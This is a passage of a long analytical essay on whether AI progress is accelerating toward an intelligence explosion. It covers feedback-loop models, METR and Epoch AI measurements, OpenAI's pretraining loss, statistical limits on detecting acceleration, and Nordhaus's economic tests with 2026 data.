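Tadepalli's estimate of 3.45 for the returns on capability looks too optimistic when compared with the laboratories' own counts. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, AI would take over about 65 percent of the remaining human work in five months. Over five months of 2026, the human share fell by only about a quarter at Anthropic and one twentieth at Google DeepMind. Putting those rates into Tadepalli's formula gives returns of about 1 for Anthropic and 0.2 for DeepMind. This is only a rough check, because the laboratories count the work people hand over to AI, and AI may be able to do more than that. But it suggests that capability supports the case for continued acceleration less strongly than it would if the returns were 3.45.

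Tadepalli also drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges many times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. Efficiency alone was too slow in 37 percent, capability alone in 7 percent, and both in another 7 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges are partly a matter of choice and the data are weak. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely, and AI that chooses research directions better than any person can, which could make one more likely.

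### The time each round takes

In GovAI's equation, improvement is continuous, so each small gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, researchers have to find an improvement and build it into a model before that model can do better research. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one such round the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. So A can't reach infinity by a fixed date, however much each round achieves, though it can still grow faster than exponentially.

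Ord illustrates the effect of shrinking rounds with an example that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose digital researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last and infinitely many fit into four years. The example fails if any step, such as building a chip factory, has a minimum length.

Training is probably the slowest step in improving AI software, because large runs can take three months or more. In GovAI's central case, the third doubling already takes less than three months. If each round takes at least three months and can do no more than double A, nine doublings take 29 months instead of 17. Progress at the end is then only 1.5 times as fast as today, instead of more than ten times as fast.

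These limits may be too strict. A round could bring much more than a doubling, because more and better AI researchers would be working on each one. Laboratories can also improve a model without repeating its main training run, and more efficient methods shorten the run itself. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate until the generation time stopped falling, then continue exponentially at a much higher rate, and finally level off. Even a speedup that stopped at tenfold could be dangerously fast, since it would fit ten years of progress into each year.

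### Naam's estimate

Naam, the most skeptical, estimated in a September 2026 guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. Naam expects AI to keep improving very fast without a runaway loop, but admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

If Naam's measure of strength works like r, with a threshold of 1, the loop now has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Of the estimates above, only the one that excludes scale-dependent gains is that low. In GovAI's model, with β at about 1, this strength implies a λ of 0.1 to 0.2. Doubling the number of researchers would then speed up progress by only 7 to 15 percent, and losing nine tenths of them would slow it by only 21 to 37 percent. GovAI expects such a loss to slow progress dramatically, which seems right for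 human researchers. Losing nine tenths of the copies of one AI model may matter less, because the copies are likely to have similar ideas and make the same mistakes. Naam's argument is therefore strongest where it relies on the poor results of parallel agents, and better ways of dividing work among them would weaken it.

Some of Naam's other evidence is about how soon full automation will come, not what would happen afterward. Naam points out that in July, OpenAI's agents had an 80 percent success rate on research tasks without help only when the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes. That is a reason to expect full automation later, but it provides little evidence about r.

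In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economist Noah Smith cites a similar conclusion from Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. GovAI's model already includes this, since any β above zero means ideas get harder to find. Progress can still accelerate if automation increases research effort fast enough to compensate.

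### The link to theories of economic growth

The feedback model comes from economics, where Charles Jones used the same equation in 1995 to describe how new ideas raise a whole economy's productivity. In Jones's model, ideas get harder to find, so productivity can't keep growing even at a steady percentage rate unless the population grows.

Full automation would restart the feedback loop between population and ideas that broke around 1880, with copies of AI software taking the place of additional people. GovAI's equation then has the same form as the hyperbolic curve that Roodman fitted to ten thousand years of world product. The exponent is 0.39 for AI software and 0.55 in Roodman's estimate for the world economy, but AI software and world product differ so much that the similarity may be a coincidence.

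The estimates for AI use recent data on algorithms and researchers, so they don't depend on guesses about ancient populations. But they share the assumption that growth follows a power law, with exponents that stay the same as A increases. Economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year, and growth in an intelligence explosion would be far faster.

Other formulas give quite different results. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy argues that designing machines may be like playing chess, where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. If the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, progress is barely faster than a straight line. Ord replies to such claims that the result can depend on the scale used to measure progress. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the usual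 rating scale, but that scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

Ord also gives a formula for growth between exponential and hyperbolic, in which A increases at a rate proportional to A × log(A). Growth keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity at a finite date. Over a short period, the curve could look much like a hyperbola. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out growth toward infinity unless we already know the right formula. If this is a reason to distrust the hyperbolic curve for world product, it is an equally good reason to be cautious about an r slightly above 1.

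## Is AI progress speeding up, and how soon could anyone tell?

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, it should be improving faster now than it was a year or two ago. Most measures show that it is, but they differ on how much faster, and a feedback loop is only one possible cause.

### The length of tasks

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which an AI model has a 50 percent chance of success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has each AI model attempt every task six times and fits a curve to estimate the model's chance of success at each task length.

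METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate the horizon grows eightfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold when it doubles every seven months.

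The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several models:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (range 5 to 66) |

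Between GPT-4 and o1, the horizon grew tenfold in 21 months, doubling every 6.3 months. Between o1 and Opus 4.6, it grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months. The second doubling time would be 4.8 months if Opus 4.6's true horizon is 5 hours, and 2.1 months if it is 66 hours. Growth was faster after o1 at either end of that range, although this comparison does not account for errors in the older estimates.

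The range is too wide to show whether growth has sped up again since then. David Rein of METR wrote of these results, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Opus 4.6 appeared two months after GPT-5.2 with twice its measured horizon, but if the true figure is 5 hours, there was no improvement. If horizons double every four months, going from 5 to 66 hours takes about 15 months.

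The noise comes from a shortage of hard tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 take a person eight hours or longer. A model that completes most of those 31 could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR released a new version with much longer tasks in November. Its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than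 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Records of actual work show slower growth than the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on the tasks its agents complete for its own researchers. The length of the tasks that the agents completed at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Four months is a short time, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved. But the comparison is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a 12-hour time horizon can do 12 hours of a researcher's work.

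### Eight curves and four measures

A faster trend in one noisy measure could be chance, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at four. One was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into one score. The others were an index of mathematics tests, an index built from WeirdML (a set of unusual machine learning problems), and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which rises in a straight line when the time horizon grows exponentially.

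Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola. To avoid favoring the curves with the most adjustable parameters, Epoch AI judged them by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to data from models released up to some date, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated.

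Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well, so the data don't show whether progress switched to a new constant rate or keeps getting faster.

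WeirdML showed no speed-up. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and companies have not trained their models for those conditions. The test also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, the three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work.

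Whether progress appears to speed up can also depend on where we divide the period. In Epoch AI's index, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 at the end of March 2025, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August, GPT-5 Pro 150.3 in October, and GPT-5.4 Pro 158.6 in March 2026. The index rose by 1.27 points a month before GPT-5 and 1.24 after it, so the rate was almost unchanged. If we divide the period at GPT-5 Pro instead, two months later, the rate nearly doubled, from 0.91 points a month to 1.69. Each score has an error of about two points either way, which is enough to explain much of the difference.

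### Pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further for particular uses. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts unseen text or code after pretraining. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gives the correct next piece of text a geometric average probability of about 37 percent. A loss of 0.76 means a probability of about 47 percent.

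In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs about 0.76. Loss fell by about 0.08 in the nearly four years from GPT-3.5 to the end of 2025 and by about 0.15 in 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown instead.

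The factor of seven depends on an unusually slow period. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 on. GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022 and GPT-4 from March 2023, so nearly all of the earlier fall came in one year. The recent fall is only about twice as fast as the fall in that year.

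GPT-4.5 is also evidence against a sudden break. OpenAI released this unusually large model in February 2025, and its loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026. OpenAI could therefore reach that loss a year earlier, at a higher cost. Part of the apparent jump in 2026 may come from OpenAI learning to reach the same loss with a model cheap enough to offer widely.

OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to "long term research and compute investments" and "only in a smaller part to automation", though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks an avalanche of AI discoveries in pretraining, much like the one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. That would be the kind of feedback loop Good described, but he is describing a possibility, not a trend in the data.

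### Progress inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence for a feedback loop comes from a report that METR published in November 2026, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. METR estimates that, on abilities that are easy to measure, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

METR was able to include three internal models that are stronger than any the public has seen. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), explains that these models help distinguish a faster pace of progress from a single large jump. The public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. In that case, later models would lie on a line parallel to the old one, but the internal models get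 further and further from that parallel line.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR then looked for the cause of the speed-up and ruled out greater computing power. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. On the simplest reading of that figure, progress without this use would be about 1.2 times as fast as before October 2025.

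Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including most of the evidence that METR found convincing. METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. But the people who made the estimate don't seem to have expected it. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If so, the estimate is stronger evidence than a company's announcement of something it has long promised.

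METR's result is also compatible with Google DeepMind's finding of no significant acceleration. DeepMind's index rose 30 percent faster after April, which is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, and the two companies may differ in how much of their research AI does.

### What could be causing it

A new training method explains the change in 2024 well. Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note that leading models' scores on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, rose from about 10 percent to about 25 percent during 2025. They attribute such gains largely to better techniques rather than bigger training runs.

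If that is the whole explanation, progress should eventually return to its old rate, though models would keep the extra gains they had made. A company that starts by using 1 percent of its training compute for a new method can increase that amount a hundredfold without buying more computers. After that, the compute used for the method can grow only as fast as the company's total supply. Progress should also remain slower on work that a computer can't check, which is what METR found in November.

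The timing doesn't quite fit this explanation. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that Epoch AI dates the faster trend in its index to early 2024, but OpenAI's first reasoning model appeared only late that year. Companies may have used similar training earlier without saying so. More seriously, reasoning does not reduce pretraining loss at all, so something else must have caused the fall in loss in 2026. That could be another one-off gain, but if one-off gains start to arrive more often, progress is speeding up, and the speed-up still needs an explanation.

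OpenAI's preferred explanation for the fall in loss is higher investment. In that case, progress should follow spending on computers and researchers, with some delay, and slow down when spending slows. Results from a given amount of computing and staff would improve no faster than before. Todd suggests looking at the price of computing, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly while chips remain scarce. Rents for older chips did rise in 2026, but an investment boom would raise them too, so the rise doesn't favor either explanation. METR found that more computing did not cause Anthropic's speed-up, which counts against the investment explanation at Anthropic, though not necessarily at OpenAI.

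The acceleration could also come partly from the measurements. OpenAI reports loss per token (a token is the short piece of text that a model predicts at each step), and it changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokens tend to be longer and therefore harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, models made some progress during the apparently flat period after GPT-4, and the later fall in loss was less sudden than it looks. Mowshowitz reports that Ord also suspects a measurement artifact in the shape of the curve, and that OpenAI held back only a small amount of data for the test. An artifact should shrink or vanish when researchers use better tests. So far, the exponential trend has held on METR's new tasks, which is mild evidence against this explanation for the time horizon.

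If a feedback loop is speeding up AI progress, that progress should keep accelerating even at a company that stops adding computers and staff. Each doubling of AI quality would take less time than the last, and the speed-up would appear first in companies' internal models. METR's report on Anthropic fits this pattern best. But even a loop with returns to research below 1 speeds up progress temporarily, so a company could be moving twice as fast because of AI and still not be at the start of an explosion.

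Over the next few months, these explanations predict nearly the same thing. If AI took over all AI research tomorrow and GovAI's central values were right, progress in the continuous version of the feedback model would be only 1.22 times as fast after three months and 1.56 times after six. METR's range for Anthropic, from 1.3 to 3, is too wide to show a change of that size.

### How the choice of scale matters

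A growth curve that bends upward on one scale can be straight on another. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles every four months and the odds of success on a task equal the horizon divided by the task's length. The table shows this progress both as a horizon and as a score on a test of eight-hour tasks.

| Months | Time horizon | Score on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 11% |
| 4 | 2 hours | 20% |
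| 8 | 4 hours | 33% |
| 12 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 | 16 hours | 67% |
| 20 | 32 hours | 80% |
| 24 | 64 hours | 89% |

The horizon grows exponentially throughout. The score's gains increase during the first year, from 9 to 13 to 17 points, and shrink in the second. Someone who plotted the logarithm of the horizon would see a straight line and conclude, also correctly, that the growth rate had not changed.

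"Faster than exponential" therefore means little until we know what is growing and why that scale is the right one. Ord points out that researchers have no agreed conception of intelligence to measure, and that most tests avoid the problem by counting the share of tasks a system solves. GovAI's feedback model instead measures how efficiently software uses computing power, which is why Ord says such models describe an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Because these models concern efficiency, a rise in test scores can't directly confirm them.

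An AI's time horizon could grow faster than exponentially, and even reach infinity at a finite date, without any feedback loop. If an AI became as good as a skilled person at tasks of every length, no task would be long enough to bring its success rate down to 50 percent, so its horizon would be infinite even though its ability was only human.

Pretraining loss has the opposite problem. Code is never completely predictable, so loss can't fall below some floor, and nobody knows where that floor is. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13 percent of the loss above the floor if the floor is 0.3, but 38 percent if it is 0.6. OpenAI expects progress on loss to appear to slow near the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in ability. The published curve could therefore flatten even if a feedback loop were under way.

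Comparisons of dates are safer than comparisons of slopes because they depend less on the choice of scale. If a model, tested in the same way, reaches a given level in half the time people expected from the old trend, it arrived early on any scale. METR's statement that Anthropic's models have improved twice as fast compares slopes, so it depends on a point at the top of the index being worth about as much as a point further down.

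### How soon an ideal observer could tell

Even with a perfect scale, it takes time to distinguish acceleration from luck. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate how much in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. They use GovAI's feedback model with its central values, but replace smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies software quality by the same factor, and better software makes the next one likely to come sooner. They stress that the resulting dates illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

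If software improves in steps of 10 percent, the first step takes 19 days on average. If progress is steady, every later step also takes 19 days on average. If progress is accelerating, the pace of research in GovAI's model rises with software quality to the power 0.39, so each step makes the next ones arrive 1.1^0.39 = 1.038 times as fast. The average wait then falls by 3.7 percent with each step, and software quality in the model becomes infinite after 17.0 months on average.

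The observer in this calculation knows all these numbers and sees every improvement as it arrives. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer has to decide once whether progress is steady or accelerating. At a 5 percent error level, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent and so is the chance of missing a real acceleration. For small improvements, the number needed is approximately:

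n = (12 × z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3)

Here z is 1.645, the point on a standard bell curve with 5 percent of cases beyond it, and ℓ, the logarithm of the speed-up from each improvement, is 0.39 × ln(1.1), or 0.0372. The formula gives 28.6, which rounds up to 29 improvements. The exact answer is 30, because the error is still 5.4 percent after 29 improvements and falls to 4.5 percent after 30. The thirtieth improvement arrives after 11.4 months on average, which leaves 5.6 months before the blow-up.

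By then the software is 1.1^30, or about 17, times as good as at the start, and improvements are arriving three times as fast. Even an ideal observer needs this long to notice because the waits between improvements vary so much, with a standard deviation as large as their average. After ten improvements, the average wait has fallen from 19 days to 13, but even in a steady process many waits are shorter than 13 days. Only the later waits are clearly shorter than steady progress would produce. The evidence grows with roughly the cube of the number of improvements, so the first 15 provide only about an eighth as much as all 30.

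The size of the improvements makes a large difference, as the results of Li and colleagues show:

| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Average time to the decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 months | about 8 days |

An observer could detect the acceleration with more than half the time remaining if progress consists of many small steps, but would get almost no warning if it depends on a few breakthroughs. AI research has both kinds of progress, and nobody has good data on how much there is of each.

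### Why real observers need longer

Real observers don't know the starting rate and have to estimate it from the same record they are searching for a change. Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that this requires about 1.59 times as many improvements. For improvements of 10 percent, that would be about 48 instead of 30, and the observer would decide after roughly 14 months, with less than three months left.

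Observers also don't know how strong the acceleration would be. Very weak acceleration is almost indistinguishable from steady progress, so no test that uses a fixed number of improvements can keep the error low for every possible strength. An observer has to choose the smallest acceleration worth detecting and accept that the test may miss anything weaker.

The ideal observer also knows when the acceleration would have started. In reality, AI gradually takes over more of the research, so there may be no clear starting date. People also check the charts each time a company releases a model, rather than once after a preset number of improvements, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. With 20 independent checks and a 5 percent chance of error at each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Repeated checks of a growing record are not independent, so the actual chance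 is lower, but observers who keep checking still need a stricter standard.

Outsiders see releases, test scores and papers, not the individual improvements behind them. A single release may combine dozens of improvements and appear months after researchers made them. Li and colleagues show that no summary of the full record of improvements can do better than the record itself, so an observer who sees only one test score for dozens of improvements is worse off than one who sees the full record. The scores are also noisy, and the tests run out of hard problems when observers most need them.

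In the ideal experiment, the only alternative to steady progress is a feedback loop. A positive result at the 5 percent level would then have a likelihood ratio of at least 95/5, or 19, enough to raise a probability of 20 percent to about 83 percent. But a new training method or a surge of investment could also make improvements arrive faster and produce a positive result, so the probability of a feedback loop should then rise much less. The observer would also need evidence about the cause, such as records of which improvements came from AI and what happened when researchers worked without it. METR's work at Anthropic was valuable because METR could look at some of this evidence, but the redactions removed much of that value for everyone else.

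Detection would not give a precise date for the blow-up either. In the model, the expected time remaining shrinks as progress accelerates, but the uncertainty stays a constant percentage of that time. Li and colleagues calculate that if a response takes twelve months to prepare, work on it must begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months for it to be ready before the blow-up with 95 percent probability. This assumes that each improvement doubles software quality. GovAI's calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already below that threshold.

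## Does the economy show signs of a transition?

A transition is a change in the growth of the whole economy, so economic statistics are the most direct place to look for one. Growth is still ordinary, but other quantities might change first. The main attempt to identify and check these quantities is *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* by the economist William Nordhaus (2015). He uses "singularity" for a point after which growth accelerates without limit, and in practice for growth above 20 percent a year. He revised the paper in January 2017 and published the final version in 2021. The results below are from the 2017 revision.

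### A model with information capital

Nordhaus's model has two inputs. One is information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. The other stands for everything else, above all labor, and grows slowly. People consume part of the output and invest the rest in more information capital. The growth of output is then a weighted average:

growth of output = α × (improvement of capital + growth of the capital stock) + (1 − α) × growth of labor

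The weight α is capital's share of national income. Its path depends on the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labor:

- If the elasticity is below 1, firms spend a shrinking share of their budgets on information as it gets cheaper. α falls toward zero, and output per person eventually stops growing, however good the computers are.
- If it is exactly 1, α stays the same and growth settles at a steady rate.
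- If it is above 1, α rises toward 1. Information capital then produces nearly everything, including more information capital, and growth accelerates without limit.

In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 percent a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages rise by 200 percent a year in year 80, even though workers' share of income falls toward zero.

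In models of this kind, the ratio of capital's share to labor's share is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. For capital's share to go from 40 to 80 percent, the ratio has to rise sixfold. That takes 7,776 times as much effective capital per worker if σ is 1.25, but only 36 times as much if σ is 2. A small error in estimating σ can therefore shift the predicted date of a transition by decades.

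Growth could also rise if consumers shift their spending toward goods that are quickly getting cheaper. This can raise total growth only to the rate of the fastest-growing sector, so it can't produce a singularity. Nordhaus found that American consumers had, if anything, shifted away from such goods, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

### The six tests

Nordhaus derived five tests from the model and added a sixth in case the official statistics were wrong. He applied them to American data up to about 2015.

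- **Is the elasticity above 1?** Earlier studies of capital and labor gave values from 0.7 to 1.25, and his own estimates for 1948 to 2014 ran from 0.66 to 1.12, depending on the method. For information-processing equipment, the figure was 1.57 over the whole period since 1929 but 0.71 since 2000. He called the result ambiguous.
- **Is productivity accelerating?** Total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined, grew fastest in the 1950s and by only 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014. The result was negative.
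- **Is capital's share of income rising?** It had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, so the result was positive. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share passes 80 percent, which at that pace would happen around 2100.
- **Is the capital stock growing faster than output?** It had grown slightly slower, so the result was negative.
- **Is information capital a growing part of all capital?** Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 4.6 percent of private capital in 1990 to 6.4 percent in 2012, while information-processing equipment fell from 4.5 to 3.7 percent. He counted this as positive, but more than a century from the threshold.
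- **Are the statistics hiding the change?** If statisticians underestimated how fast computers were improving, airlines and other industries that use computers would appear to become more productive for no visible reason. He found no broad acceleration of this kind.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Only two tests were positive, and both put it about a century away.

### The same tests with newer data

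The rest of this comparison updates Nordhaus's work with figures from 2025 and 2026. He did not make this update, and some of the newer series measure slightly different things from the ones he used.

US output per hour grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. Growth has improved, but it has not kept rising. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* gives revised figures of 3.2 percent for 2024 and 2.3 percent for 2025. The 3.6 percent in the Tribune's headline is the annualized rate for a single quarter, and such rates vary widely.

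Output per hour also rises when workers have more machines. Total factor productivity leaves out that effect, and the San Francisco Fed publishes a version that also adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, written for the Minneapolis Fed, Horwich (2026) reports that this adjusted measure has trended down since 2024. The economics newsletter The Overshoot likewise finds that excitement about productivity rests more on expectations than on hard data.

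Labor's share of income has moved further, falling to 53.0 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

A labor share of 53 percent means a capital share of 47 percent. In Nordhaus's chart of the same sector, capital's share never exceeds about 42 percent, so it has gained at least five points in eleven years. That is close to the pace he extrapolated, and at that pace capital's share would not reach 80 percent until the 2090s. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, reported a labor share of 54.1 percent for the first quarter of 2026, which is 1.1 points higher than the figure two quarters later. If capital kept gaining 1.1 points every two quarters, it would reach 80 percent in about 15 years, but two quarters are too few to extrapolate from, and some of the change may be due to revisions.

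In the model, wages accelerate while labor's share of income falls, because the economy grows even faster than pay. So far, only the share has moved as predicted. Real hourly compensation rose 1.0 percent over the last four quarters, about as slowly as real wages grew between 2000 and 2013 in Nordhaus's data. Labor's share is falling because ordinary pay increases lag behind ordinary productivity growth, which could happen for many reasons other than AI.

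Investment has shifted toward computing without rising as a share of output. Horwich reports that capital spending by the five largest investors in AI data centers was $200 billion in 2024 and will approach $1 trillion by 2027. Private investment of all kinds is about $5.5 trillion a year, and its share of American output has been roughly flat since 2018 because housing and, to a lesser extent, other construction have shrunk. While that share stays flat, the capital stock is unlikely to grow much faster than output.

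| Test | Nordhaus's result | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity above 1 | Ambiguous | Still ambiguous, though rising AI spending hints at it |
| Accelerating productivity | Negative | Negative; faster than in the 2010s but not accelerating |
| Rising capital share | Positive, threshold around 2100 | Positive, threshold in the 2090s |
| Capital growing faster than output | Negative | Probably negative, since total investment is flat |
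| Growing share of information capital | Positive, over a century away | Probably more positive, given the jump in equipment spending |
| Hidden productivity gains | Negative | No sign of them in the economy-wide measures |

### What the investment boom explains

The investment boom directly accounts for the shift toward information capital, because data center equipment is information capital. Chips lose most of their value within a few years, so information capital's share of the capital stock will stay high only if companies keep buying new equipment.

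The boom also explains why total spending on AI is rising even as AI gets cheaper. That pattern normally indicates an elasticity above 1, but companies are building data centers for customers they expect to have later. Purchases by the firms and people who use AI are a better test of the elasticity. These are growing fast too, but are still a tiny part of the economy.

Some of the recent growth in output probably comes from the AI boom rather than more productive work. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that AI has so far added more to demand than to the economy's capacity to produce. Part of this demand comes from shareholders, who feel richer and spend more. McKay estimates that this adds 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP to consumption each year. A fall in share prices would reverse this effect.

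The decline in labor's share is harder to attribute to the boom, because it began around 2000. AI may have sped up the decline recently, but the existing trend would probably have brought the share to a record low around now anyway.

Software should show the effects of AI before the economy as a whole does, because programmers use AI more than almost anyone. If AI made software much cheaper to produce, competition should push its price down. The official software price indexes used to fall, but have been flat or rising since generative AI arrived, partly because the consumer index includes flash drives and similar storage, whose prices have jumped because data centers need the same memory chips. Even so, Horwich finds no sign in these indexes that AI has made software cheaper, and output per worker in information services is still within its normal range. This is stronger evidence than the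 lack of a boom in national productivity, because national figures could hide a large change in one small sector.

### What interest rates should do

Financial markets could register a transition before it happens, because the price of a long-term bond depends on what investors expect decades ahead. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that an expected transition should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill them have little reason to save either. In both cases, lenders become scarce and interest rates rise. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

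real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × expected growth

Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 30 percent raises the interest rate by 28 percentage points.

The link between growth and interest rates has some support outside AI. Chow and colleagues compare yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with later growth, and find that higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The periods overlap, so there are far fewer independent cases than data points, but surveys of inflation expectations from 89 countries give similar results. In an earlier blog post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, and wrote that either a transition was unlikely within that time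 or markets were badly underestimating AI.

Low interest rates can show that investors don't consider a transition probable, but not that they dismiss the possibility. Suppose investors see a probability p that a bond's payout will be worthless to them when it comes due, because they are dead or because everyone is so rich that money hardly matters. The bond's price then falls by the fraction p, and its yearly yield rises by −ln(1 − p) divided by the number of years. With a 50 percent probability, the yield on a 30-year bond rises by 2.3 percentage points, which would be easy to notice. With a 10 percent probability, it rises by only 0.35 points, which could easily be masked by other influences on yields.

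Interest rates might also respond differently. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If AI brings goods that nobody can buy today, such as a cure for a fatal disease, people might save more to afford them, which would push rates down. In contrast, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that people who are wealthy when advanced AI arrives will control more of its labor. In the model, everyone therefore competes to own capital beforehand, and one-year interest rates reach 10 to 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent otherwise.

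Actual rates are far below that. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) reports that forecasters raised their median forecast of productivity growth over the next ten years from 1.3 percent in 2023 to 1.8 percent in early 2026. The long-run real interest rate implied by their forecasts rose from about 1.0 to 1.7 percent. Both changes are in the direction a transition would require, but each is less than one percentage point.

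### What bond and share prices have done

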